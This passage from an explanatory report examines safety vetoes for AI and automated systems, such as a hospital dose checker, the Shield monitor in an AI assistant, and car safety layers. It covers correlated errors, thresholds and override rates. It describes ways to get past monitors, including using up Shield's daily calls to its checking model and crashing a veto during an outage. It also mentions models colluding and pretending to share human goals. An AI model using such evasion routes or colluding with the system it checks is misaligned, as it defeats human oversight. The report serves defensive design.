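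The second checker also tests whether the safety plan arrived within a set time window, and it stores the last plan that passed its checks. If the next plan is late or invalid, the checker can use the stored plan, as long as it still fits the vehicle's current state. For example, a plan to pull onto the hard shoulder is no use once the shoulder has ended. The patent describes a design, so it isn't evidence of how often the design would prevent a crash.

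Simple checkers tend to be stricter than they need to be. A checker might require a wide gap around every obstacle because this is easy to compute, and so keep the car out of a narrow alley it could have driven through safely. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* that letting a confident doer overrule the checker, as designers are tempted to do in such cases, defeats the checker's purpose, because a malfunctioning doer can be confident too. A less strict checker has to be more complex, and they say designers must accept that trade-off.

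They also criticise designs that rely on the doer to report its own failures. A common method is a heartbeat, a regular signal meant to show that the software is running, but a timer in the computer may keep sending it after most of the driving software has crashed. A doer may also pass every health check and work exactly as designed, yet still be unsafe.

To find such weaknesses, Koopman, Kane and Black suggest assuming that the doer is malicious and understands every detail of the design. If it could still cause harm, it is safety-relevant and needs the same rigour as the checker. In the hospital, a specialist model that could supply `weight_kg` itself could get almost any dose approved by reporting a heavier patient, which is one more reason for the contract to bar it from filling in clinical values. The same reasoning applies to anything the checker leaves out. If the veto tested dose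 sizes but ignored drug interactions, the hospital would be relying on the specialist model alone to avoid them.

### Choosing between fail closed, fail open and a fallback

After the veto blocks a proposed action, the system can either stop or do something else that is safe, and the designer has to choose which. If the veto crashes or times out, the action has not been checked, and letting it through is a third option.

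A rough calculation helps. Let $p$ be the share of proposals that are hazardous, $H$ the harm if a hazardous one goes ahead, $S$ the harm of stopping, and $F$ the harm of using the fallback, including the chance that it goes wrong. The average cost per proposal is then:

- $pH$ for failing open
- $S$ for failing closed
- $F$ for the fallback

The designer picks the option with the smallest expected harm. In the hospital, 2% of proposed doses are hazardous, so failing closed is better than failing open whenever a hazardous dose would do more than 50 times as much harm as a delay. This is easily true of a new blood-pressure tablet that can wait for a pharmacist to check it. It may not be true of an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis, for whom a long delay can be fatal. The hospital needs a fallback for such cases, such as a doctor at the bedside who checks the dose by hand and releases it.

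Suppose one in a thousand of a shop's card payments is fraudulent and the average sale is £40. Letting a payment through unchecked costs about 4p on average, while turning a customer away costs perhaps £5 in lost profit, so failing open is sensible, with a cap on the amount. For a large bank transfer, a few minutes' wait does little harm and a fraudulent transfer may be impossible to recover, so the bank should fail closed.

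| Action | Harm from stopping | Response when the veto is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Large bank transfer | A short delay | Fail closed |
| Small card payment | A lost sale | Fail open, up to a cap |
| New routine prescription | A delay of hours, usually harmless | Fail closed and call a pharmacist |
| Infusion that keeps a patient's blood pressure up | Possibly fatal | Continue at the last approved rate and sound an alarm |
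| Car in traffic | Loss of control | Follow the last approved safety plan |

The last two rows show why "fail closed" needs a precise definition. Blocking every command to a car would leave nobody steering it. The fallback command must have passed a check beforehand, and it should expire, because an infusion pump's last approved rate may be reasonable for ten minutes and wrong after an hour.

The calculation treats $p$ as fixed, which is safe only if the veto fails by accident. An attacker who can crash the veto will do so just before submitting something harmful, so $p$ may be close to 1 for proposals that arrive during the outage. Where attacks are likely, failing open is hard to justify even if it comes out better on everyday figures.

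### Parallax, a software example

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies several of these ideas to a personal AI assistant that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The assistant's language model runs in an operating-system process that cannot access files or use tools. This process can only send proposals to a second process, the engine, which contains the tools and a veto module called Shield. At startup, the first process tries several forbidden actions, such as writing a file, and the system does not start if any succeeds.

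Shield checks proposals in four tiers, starting with the cheapest:

| Tier | What checks the proposal | Median time | Attacks blocked in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed rules about action types and file paths | Under 1 ms | 43 |
| 1 | 37 pattern rules and a trained classifier, either of which can block | 1.9 s | 163 |
| 2 | A second language model | 2.1 s | 73 |
| 3 | The user | Not reported | 1 |

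Fixed rules handle the clear cases, such as requests for stored passwords, which they deny, and the second language model handles ambiguous ones. This model receives only the action type and its contents, without the conversation history, so that an attacker has fewer ways to manipulate it. It must also repeat a secret string in its answer. Shield blocks the action if the string is missing, because text inside the proposal may have hijacked the model. If Shield asks the user and gets no answer within 300 seconds, it denies the action.

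This is close to a reference monitor. The language model has no tools of its own, so every action has to pass through Shield, and compiled code protects Shield's main files from changes. The design does worse on size, because the engine also runs the tools, a memory system and a web server. Fokou acknowledges that the whole scheme fails if anyone compromises the engine.

Fokou describes the design as "fail-closed everywhere", and an error in any tier is supposed to block the action. The exception is the trained classifier, which is a separate download. If the engine doesn't find it at startup, the system logs one warning and continues with the pattern rules alone. A user who skips the download therefore runs a weaker veto, and the missing classifier doesn't block any action. The dosing contract would treat such a veto as an unapproved version and hold every order.

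The first three models Fokou tried refused all the attacks themselves, so those tests did not measure Shield's performance. He then bypassed the assistant and sent harmful actions straight to the veto. In the default setting, Shield blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. In a stricter setting, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of those 18 errors. It was trained on text written to manipulate language models, so it often misclassified ordinary emails and file contents.

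Sending attacks directly to the veto is a good method that other builders should copy, but the results probably overstate how well Shield works. Early runs exposed gaps, which Fokou closed by adding new deny rules and 17 patterns before reporting the final figures. The 280 attacks were therefore used both to improve the rules and to test them. A fresh set of attacks, written by someone else, would be a fairer test. Zero false vetoes in only 50 legitimate actions is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Anderson's panel objected more broadly to testing by attack, writing that if the attackers fail, one can conclude only that the system's security is unknown.

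Fokou's claim that the system remains safe with only Tiers 0 and 1 conflicts with his own figures. The second language model accounted for 73 of the 280 blocked attacks, but by default Shield allows only 100 calls a day to that model and then continues without it. An attacker who used up those calls first could have got about a quarter of the attacks through, unless something else would have stopped them.

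Shield's position also gives it a blind spot. If a compromised assistant writes a harmful script to disk and then runs it, Shield checks the file write and the run command, but it doesn't analyse what the script will do. A control where the effect occurs, such as a firewall that limits which addresses the computer can contact, could still stop some of the damage. For local files, Parallax takes a snapshot before each destructive action so that the user can restore the earlier version. Fokou notes that a snapshot can't undo a sent email, and it can't undo a drug injection either.

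### Timeouts, latency and cost

A deadline has to be long enough for the slowest acceptable answer. Parallax's second language model took 2.1 seconds at the median and 4.8 seconds at the 99th percentile. With the hospital's two-second limit, more than half of the model's answers would arrive too late, and a system that fails closed would hold all those orders even though nothing had broken. With a five-second limit, less than 1% would be late, and a five-second wait rarely matters for a drug order.

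A car moving at 72 km/h travels 40 metres during a two-second wait, which raises its stopping distance from 27 to 67 metres. The slowest decision that Jäger and colleagues measured, 4.13 milliseconds, would add about 8 centimetres. They warn that methods which calculate every possible future state during operation may not finish within the control cycle, and an unfinished safety check gives no protection. A veto for fast physical systems therefore has to do most of its computation in advance.

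Another reason to let fixed rules settle the easy cases is that each call to a second model adds a fee and a delay. But if those calls have a spending limit, the veto stops working when the limit is reached, and the contract should specify what happens then. If the budget runs out at 3 p.m., for example, the evening's ambiguous orders will either wait for a person to review them or go through with a weaker check.

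The strongest practical objection to failing closed is that it makes the veto a single point of failure for the whole service. Even a veto that runs 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and if those hours fall in one outage, every new order on every ward joins one queue. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the hospital can do so by crashing the veto, without getting a bad dose past it. Staff who have been through such an outage will also press for a way to switch the veto off.

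A second identical copy of the veto on another server keeps the service running when one machine crashes, but it catches no extra hazards and won't help if a faulty update crashes both. For that case, the hospital could keep a much simpler backup check on separate equipment, with little more than a maximum dose for each drug.

Suppose an outage affects 100 of the 10,000 dose recommendations, two of them hazardous, and the backup catches half of all hazardous doses and wrongly blocks 3% of safe ones. Failing closed would hold all 100 orders. Failing open would release them all, including the two hazardous doses. The backup would hold about four orders and release one hazardous dose. Whether that is acceptable depends on the drug, so the hospital might use the backup for routine tablets and keep holding every order for opioids and chemotherapy.

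## Making the veto independent of the model it checks

A second copy of the hospital's veto catches no extra hazards. A veto that looks quite different from the specialist model can have a similar problem if the two tend to make mistakes on the same patients, because it will then miss many of the doses it is meant to stop. How often they make mistakes on the same patients depends largely on what they share.

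### What the two components can share

There are at least seven things to check. Each row of the table gives one hypothetical fault that would defeat both the specialist model and the veto.

| Shared item | A fault that defeats both |
|---|---|
| Base model | The underlying language model confuses two drugs with similar names, so it proposes the wrong one and then approves it |
| Training data | Both learned from prescribing records that predate a lower dose limit |
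| Input data | A clerk enters a child's weight in pounds as kilograms |
| Prompt | Both receive an instruction template that describes every patient as an adult |
| Hardware | The server's clock stops, so an old kidney result looks recent to both |
| Supplier | The supplier replaces both models overnight with a version that misreads decimal points |
| Team | The same developers misunderstand a rule for children's doses and build it into both |

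A rule-based veto has no base model, training data or prompt, but it can still share the other four with the model it checks. Hardware faults are easiest to handle when they cause a crash, because a system that fails closed will hold the order. The stopped clock is harder to handle because both components keep producing output and nothing looks broken. A later section covers a further kind of dependence, control over the veto's off switch.

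The oldest evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately so that one team's mistakes don't affect the others' versions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson tested this idea and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial common failures.

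A supplier that provides both the model and the veto can change both without telling anyone. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested one model for 112 batches of test cases, and a different version answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a field naming the model behind each call. This is a good reason to fill in the dosing contract's `veto_version` field from the supplier's response rather than from a configuration file.

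Buying the two models from different suppliers does not ensure that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so upgrading both components could make each one better but the pair less independent.

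How much two models' errors overlap varies widely between pairs, so it is worth measuring. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the comparisons in which at least one of two models is wrong and reports the share in which both give the same wrong answer. In four example pairs on hard science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

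### What a correlation costs

In the running example, the specialist model errs on 2% of cases and the veto misreads 10%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.2%, or 20 missed doses in 10,000 cases. This calculation is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the veto is no more likely to misread a patient whom the specialist model has got wrong.

Let $p_1$ be the share of cases on which the specialist model errs and $p_2$ the share that the veto misreads. A misreading here is any misjudgement that would hide a hazardous dose, whether or not the specialist model proposed one. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two kinds of failure, which is 0 when they are independent. The share of cases on which both fail is

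$$P_{\text{both}} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With the hospital's figures, the square root is 0.042. A correlation of 0.2 therefore adds 0.0084 to the original 0.002, and the number of hazardous doses that pass rises from 20 to 104.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Hazardous doses passed, of 200 | Miss rate on the specialist's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 41 | 20.5% |
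| 0.1 | 62 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 104 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 146 | 73% |
| 0.43 | 200 | 100% |

The veto misreads 1,000 of the 10,000 cases in every row. The rows differ only in how many of those misreadings fall on the 200 patients the specialist model also got wrong.

A correlation of 0.2 sounds modest, but it is almost half the maximum here. Two failures with different rates can't correlate perfectly, and Yang gives the limit for $p_1 \le p_2$:

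$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

For the hospital, this value is about 0.43, and at that correlation the veto catches none of the specialist's errors. The correlation can also be slightly negative, which is better than independence. At about −0.05, the veto would catch all of the specialist's errors while still misreading 10% of cases overall.

Reliability engineers often use a different measure for common-cause failure, the beta factor, which Yang describes as the probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause disables the others too. Suppose 5% of the specialist's 200 errors come from faults, such as a wrong patient weight, that also prevent the veto from catching them. Those 10 hazardous doses all pass. If the veto misses 10% of the other 190, another 19 pass, for a total of 29.

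This version of the calculation helps the hospital decide what to fix. Halving the veto's miss rate on the other 190 doses would bring the total down to about 20. Even perfect rules would leave the 10 that come from shared faults. To reduce those, the hospital has to remove the shared cause, for example by having the veto take the patient's weight from scales on the ward instead of from the same typed field.

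### Measuring the veto on the specialist's own errors

The dosing contract guarantees that the veto will miss at most 10% of the hazardous doses in an agreed test set. If pharmacists write those doses, the veto could meet the guarantee and still miss 52% of the hazardous doses that the specialist model proposes. The veto therefore has to be measured on the specialist model's own errors.

The clearest evidence comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six small vision-language models answered questions about scans and other medical pictures. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation, and on average it accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones.

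That could simply mean the models are lenient. So Jin and colleagues gave every model wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. They then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept. All six were still more likely to accept their own mistakes, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high as for other models' mistakes.

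If those odds applied to the hospital, a veto that misses 10% of other models' hazardous doses would miss about 20% to 49% of the hazardous doses its own model proposed, so 41 to 97 of the 200 would pass. This is only an illustration, because small models judging images may behave quite differently from larger ones checking prescriptions.

Other results suggest that a checker should be tested on errors from a model as strong as the one in use. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking advanced mathematics, three models all caught errors by the weakest of the three more easily than errors by the two stronger ones. GPT-5 was an exception to the pattern of models being more likely to accept their own errors, as it caught its own mistakes better than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found the smallest gains when a model checked itself and the greatest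 potential gains when the checker came from another model family. It also found that a strong problem-solver was more likely to accept a wrong solution if that model or a related one had written it.

The hospital can measure the veto's miss rate by running the specialist model on past records and having pharmacists mark the hazardous doses without seeing the veto's decisions. The miss rate is the share of those hazardous doses that the veto allows. The pharmacists have to review allowed doses as well as blocked ones, because every miss is a dose the veto allowed. This takes a lot of work, since only one recommendation in 50 is hazardous and a precise estimate requires many hazardous doses. Two misses in 20 hazardous doses are compatible with a true miss rate of about 3% to 30%, while 20 misses in 200 narrow the range to about 7% to 15%.

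Even this measurement misses errors in the patient's record. If the recorded weight is wrong, pharmacists who read the same record will accept it and mark the resulting overdose as safe. Finding those cases takes outside evidence, such as a second weighing or a record of what happened to the patient afterwards.

### Getting more from a shared model

A hospital may have only one suitable model and need it both to propose answers and to check them. Jin and colleagues tried two remedies. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because in 79.0% of cases the model repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it. Relying more on the image didn't separate right from wrong answers either. When the researchers replaced an image with a similar one, the model kept 66.4% of its mistaken approvals and 70.4% of its correct ones.

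Asking a narrower question worked better. The model first found a specific visual difference between the proposed answer and a rival one. A fresh copy of the model then examined that detail without seeing either answer, and its observation decided the verdict. This caught 23.9% of the mistaken approvals but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. A dosing system could similarly ask "What is the latest eGFR in this record?" and compare the number with the drug's limit, instead of asking "Is this dose safe?"

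*VeriHarness* (2026), which covers checks on long tasks, explains why a second pass by the same model can still find errors. The checker can have different information and a narrower goal, and it can apply checks that people wrote after earlier failures. A model that did not look up a drug interaction while choosing a dose may find the interaction when looking up interactions is its only task. But if the model has learned the wrong dose limit, it will probably apply that limit in both passes.

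### Rules compared with a second language model

Yang measured whether different kinds of checks fail on different cases. The study used 1,119 proposed actions by AI agents, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check compared the text of each action against 174 fixed patterns. The other four were language models that read the action and gave a verdict.

The patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the models missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 1.4% of actions, and they both missed 1.3%. Two language models that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, almost five times as many.

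Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of dangerous actions. By this measure, changing the kind of check made much more difference than changing the supplier. When referring an action to a person counts as a miss, two language models equal about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the patterns plus one language model equal about 1.9 to 2.1. Pairing a model from another supplier, DeepSeek, with each of the other four gave only 1.26 to 1.34.

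These correlations are between two checks, but the hospital needs to know the correlation between a check and the model that proposes the dose. The same pattern seems likely if the specialist is also a language model, but Yang didn't test this.

A check that fails on different cases from the model can still be poor. The standard patterns missed 53% of the dangerous actions involving cloud computing, which they were not written for. Yang reports that the study detected no coupling between the patterns and the models, but the data left too wide a range of possible values to establish independence. On another team's collection of risky code, the patterns were only about halfway between full coupling and independence. None of the tests involved an attacker who adapted to the checks.

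A check can also improve without making the whole system safer. Yang added patterns for cloud computing, which lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new patterns caught nothing that any group of three language models had missed. A hospital choosing between two new vetoes should therefore compare how many unsafe doses each would catch that the current system misses, rather than their separate accuracies.

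### Shared failure modes among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems behave safely. They compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail at once only one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance of failure is 10%, which is worse than using the single technique.

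Dung and Mai argue that no single technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, so developers have to combine several, and the benefit depends on how far the techniques' failures overlap. A less reliable technique can therefore deserve more research than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions. Dung and Mai also argue that developers should be more cautious about building dangerous systems if the available techniques share weaknesses.

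To look for overlap, they take seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judge from the literature whether each technique is vulnerable to each condition. The conditions are:

- developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals
- AI systems collude with each other
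- narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely
- checking a task is not much easier than doing it
- a model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit current training methods. They train a model on human ratings, another AI's ratings, or a weaker supervisor's judgements. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the five conditions on the list other than cost and collusion. The last two of these are also vulnerable to collusion. Dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques.

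The most promising pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Debate covers early deception and representation engineering covers most of the other conditions, leaving mainly dangerous generalisation uncovered. It is unknown whether the two can work together in practice.

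The argument that overlap matters is sound, but the grid is weaker evidence about how much overlap exists. It records expert judgements rather than measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. For example, iterated amplification builds a stronger model from larger tasks that people have broken into many small ones. The table marks it as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

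Two techniques can also share a weakness without always failing together. Suppose a condition occurs 10% of the time, and two techniques fail only under that condition, each half the time and independently of the other. Each fails 5% of the time overall, and both fail together 2.5% of the time. That is ten times the 0.25% that multiplying their overall failure rates would give, but half the 5% that would result if they always failed together.

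Dung and Mai leave out the monitoring of running systems, which includes vetoes, but they consider it a promising extra layer because it differs so much from training methods. Some of the conditions apply to a veto too. For example, a language-model veto might collude with the specialist model, which a fixed dose limit can't do.

### An adviser that shares the operators' model

A reviewer can have a separate role without being a separate model. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) puts a team of five AI agents in charge of a simulated nuclear control room. Four operate the plant, and the fifth, a safety adviser, reviews their decisions. The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core, and a session fails if the plant loses any of them. This is a text simulation rather than a realistic model of a reactor, but the measure of harm doesn't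 depend on another AI's opinion.

The adviser can have four levels of authority:

| Level | What the adviser can do |
|---|---|
| A0, disabled | Nothing, because no adviser is running |
| A1, advisory | Report concerns but not veto |
| A2, soft veto | Block an action, though the senior operator may override with a recorded reason |
| A3, hard veto | Block an action, with no override |

The experiment compared eight combinations of conditions under hostile pressure. The plant was either running steadily or had a small coolant leak, the team had none or all of ten optional guardrails, and the adviser was disabled or advisory. Each combination had 72 sessions per model, minus a few lost to simulator errors. The figures below are the percentage of sessions in which the plant lost a safety function.

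| Plant and guardrails | GPT-5.4 mini: no adviser → adviser | Claude Haiku 4.5: no adviser → adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, none | 26.4 → 18.1 | 38.2 → 33.3 |
| Steady, all ten | 20.8 → 1.4 | 33.3 → 43.1 |
| Leak, none | 23.6 → 40.3 | 40.8 → 33.3 |
| Leak, all ten | 29.2 → 29.2 | 44.4 → 33.3 |

In the second row, with a steady plant and all guardrails on, adding the adviser almost eliminated failures for one model and increased them for the other. Lee and colleagues found in the logs that the adviser running on Claude Haiku 4.5 approved many requests that the one running on GPT-5.4 mini rejected.

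The adviser and all the operators ran on the same model in every session. The adviser was meant to review decisions independently, but whatever misled the operators could mislead it too. The experiment can't show how much this mattered, because no team had operators on one model and an adviser on the other. Testing such mixed teams would be the obvious next step.

The result is also of little use for judging vetoes, because the grid included only the disabled and advisory levels. One of the ten guardrails is a veto channel for the adviser, which seems inconsistent with an advisory level that cannot veto. Each cell used a single random seed, and Lee and colleagues say that the largest differences need repeated runs. In the second row, the increase for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 24 sessions to 31 could easily be chance, but the decrease for GPT-5.4 mini from 15 sessions to 1 is much harder to explain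 by chance.

For GPT-5.4 mini, the adviser helped in two rows, made no difference in one and was followed by many more failures in the fourth. Adding the adviser lowered the average failure rate across the four rows by about 3 percentage points for both models, so the grid doesn't show that advisers generally help one model and harm the other. But a builder can't assume that an adviser that worked with one model in one situation will work with a different model or situation.

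### Could four different models form a better check?

Lee and colleagues also replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against four models, adding Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B. Every model received the same messages in the same order, so the results are directly comparable. The models failed in 17, 13, 18 and 17 sessions. At least one model failed in 50 of the sessions, but there was no session in which all four failed.

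This suggests using a panel of models that acts only if they all agree. If at least one member objected in each of the 50 sessions, the panel would have prevented every failure in the set. Lee and colleagues call this an upper bound because they calculated it from separate runs and never operated a panel. A real panel would add delay and cost and would need a way to settle disagreements. Its members might also share prompts, and an attacker could look for weaknesses that the models have in common.

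The calculation also differs from a working veto because the models were operating the plant, not judging each other's proposals. A model that avoids a dangerous action when operating the plant itself may still approve it when another model proposes it. The replay didn't measure the panel's false vetoes, which increase with every member that can block an action.

The failures that Lee and colleagues describe as nearly disjoint resemble what chance alone would produce. If four models with these failure rates failed independently, at least one would fail in about 55 sessions, two or more in about 9, and all four in only 0.02. In the experiment, two or more failed in 13 sessions, so the failures overlapped slightly more than independence predicts.

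Near-independence would still be very useful, and it looks much better than Yang's results for pairs of language models. One possible reason is randomness. If a model's success varies from run to run, its failures will seem independent of another model's even when both have the same weaknesses. Replaying the sessions twice against the same model would help show whether the near-independence is real or due to randomness, but each model had only one run.

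### The case against strict separation

A drawback of independence is that a check that knows less about a case has to block more safe actions, because it can't recognise harmless exceptions, such as a large morphine dose for a patient who has taken opioids for years.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synergistic Simplex* that a safety check can sometimes borrow information from the system it checks. Their design extends Perception Simplex, a version of co-author Sha's architecture in which a learned system drives a car while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles the learned system has missed.

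The safety layer in Perception Simplex uses a laser scanner (LiDAR) and a conventional geometric algorithm. Engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle whose height $y$ at distance $x$ satisfies

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this they calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the safety layer doesn't know where the lanes are, so it may also make an emergency stop for a car parked in the next lane.

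Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the lane boundaries the learned system detected. The car brakes for a missed obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores obstacles farther to the side.

Safety engineers normally forbid a check from using the learned system's outputs, because an error in that system could then disable the check. Bansal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a check can safely use outputs from functions that are independent of the one it checks. They represent the software as a graph whose arrows show the flow of information, and call two functions independent if no path of arrows leads from either one to the other. For example, if the obstacle detector fails but the lane detector works, using the lane information does not weaken the original guarantee.

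If both detectors fail, borrowing makes matters worse. Let $f_1$ be the probability that the lane fault causes harm directly, $f_2$ the probability that the missed obstacle does so when nothing stops it, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane fault also disables the safety layer. The probabilities of harm are:

- $f_1$ with strict separation
- $f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3$ with borrowing
- $f_1 + f_2 - f_1f_2$ with no safety layer

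With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 10%, 50.5% and 91%. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but its size depends on $f_3$, which their experiments don't measure.

Under a second theorem, the safety layer must not use output from anything upstream of the function it checks. If the obstacle detector and the safety layer both relied on the same image-processing step, a fault in that step could make both miss an obstacle.

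In a driving simulator, the researchers made the learned system behave as if the road were empty. When an obstacle was in the next lane, the car completed its route in 1 of 10 runs with strict separation and in 7 of 10 with borrowing, without any collisions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both designs stopped the car in time in every run, while the learned system alone always crashed.

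The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. The experiments also assume that lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues compare this with assuming that the brakes work, since a car that can't find its lane is dangerous anyway. But a faulty lane detector could now place an obstacle in the wrong lane, so that the car eases off instead of braking, whereas under strict separation it would have stopped.

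The lane and obstacle outputs in the test system were also less independent than they sound, because they came from the same neural network, which used the same camera and laser data for both. The definition rules out a path between the two functions but allows them to share an earlier step, so one bad image could spoil both outputs. The experiment couldn't reveal this because it replayed driving commands from an empty road and assumed that the lane output was correct.

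A veto module can send information to the model it checks with less risk than it can receive information from it. In another part of the design, the safety layer reports which limit the plan broke, and the planner may try again. The safety layer checks the new plan the same way and brakes if it fails, so it doesn't have to rely on the planner. In a separate simulation, the car completed 29 of 39 routes this way. The hospital veto's reason codes serve a similar purpose, as long as the specialist model can't respond by inventing clinical values.

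For the hospital, the theorems suggest which outside information the veto can use. Some doses are acceptable only for patients under continuous monitoring. The veto could use a bed-tracking system to check whether a patient is in intensive care, provided the specialist model doesn't use that system to choose the dose. To check whether a patient tolerates opioids, the veto should read the pharmacy's dispensing record rather than the specialist model's summary, which helped to produce the dose. Both components may still depend on that record, just as both parts of the car depend on the laser scanner, so the hospital also needs some way to find errors in the record, such as asking the patient what they have been taking.

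## Setting the threshold and handling overrides

Even a veto that fails on different cases from the specialist model needs a threshold, the level of estimated risk at which it blocks a proposal. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also blocks more safe proposals. If people can override the veto, they may get used to overriding the extra false vetoes and start overriding correct ones too. A stricter veto can then let more hazards through than a looser one.

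### Two settings for the hospital veto

Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold of its dose veto. The figures for the stricter setting are invented, like those for the first.

| | First setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous doses blocked, of 200 | 180 | 194 |
| Hazardous doses missed | 20 | 6 |
| Safe doses blocked, of 9,800 | 294 | 980 |
| Total blocks | 474 | 1,174 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 38% | 17% |

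The stricter setting blocks 700 more doses, of which only 14 are hazardous, so it adds 49 false vetoes for each extra hazard it catches. It also blocks 10% of safe doses, which breaks the dosing contract's limit of 3%.

Whether the extra blocks are worthwhile depends on how $H$, the harm from a hazardous dose that goes ahead, compares with $C$, the cost of blocking a safe one. If a dose has a probability $q$ of being hazardous, blocking it avoids an expected harm of $qH$ and has an expected cost of $(1-q)C$. The veto should therefore block when

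$$q > \frac{C}{H + C}$$

If a hazardous dose does 100 times as much harm as a false veto, the veto should block any dose with more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. Of the stricter setting's 700 extra blocks, 2% are correct, which makes them worthwhile on average. If a hazardous dose does only 30 times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 3% and the extra blocks are not worthwhile. The two settings break even at a ratio of 49, because the extra blocks include 49 false vetoes for each correct one.

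This calculation assumes that a blocked dose stays blocked.

### What overrides do to the comparison

Now suppose the veto is soft, so a doctor or pharmacist can release a blocked dose. Staff override 10% of correct vetoes at the first setting and 30% at the stricter one, where five blocks in six are wrong. These override rates are hypothetical, chosen to show the mechanism.

If $m$ is the veto's miss rate and $r$ is the share of correct vetoes that staff override, the share of hazardous doses that get through is

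$$m + (1-m)r$$

At the first setting, the veto misses 20 hazardous doses and staff release 18 more, so 38 get through. At the stricter setting, the veto misses only 6 but staff release 58, so 64 get through. The stricter veto protects patients better only if staff override less than about 16.5% of its correct blocks. If it were a hard veto, only the 6 missed hazardous doses would get through, but the 980 safe doses would stay blocked.

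Hospitals can miss this change in the figures they usually report. If staff also override 90% of false vetoes at both settings, they override 60% of all blocks at the first setting and 80% at the stricter one. About 94% of those overrides are justified at both settings. A hospital that tracked only the share of justified overrides would see no change, even though staff were releasing more than three times as many hazardous doses.

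### Evidence from drug-safety alerts

For decades, hospitals have used software that warns doctors about doses, allergies and drug interactions, and many researchers have studied how doctors respond. Most of these warnings are advisory checks or soft vetoes. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Reviewers in those studies, mostly pharmacists and doctors, checked patients' charts against guidelines and judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate.

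For the running example, we need the share of *correct* alerts that doctors override, and we can calculate a lower limit from the published figures. In one intensive-care study in the review, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of these overrides appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, doctors therefore accepted 7 and wrongly overrode about 10. Even if all 7 accepted alerts were correct, doctors overrode at least about 60% of correct alerts. In another intensive-care study, doctors overrode 96.8% of dose alerts, and only 43.9% of these overrides were appropriate. The same calculation gives a lower limit of 94%.

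Both results are far above the 10% and 30% assumed for the hospital. If staff overrode 60% of correct vetoes at both settings, 128 hazardous doses would get through at the first setting and 122 at the stricter one. At 94%, the totals would be 189 and 188, so the choice of threshold would make almost no difference.

But overriding an alert that reviewers think a doctor should have followed does not always harm the patient. In one study that Poly and colleagues describe, most inappropriate overrides of dose alerts led to no recorded harm, though they were riskier than appropriate ones, with 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 overridden alerts compared with 1.3.

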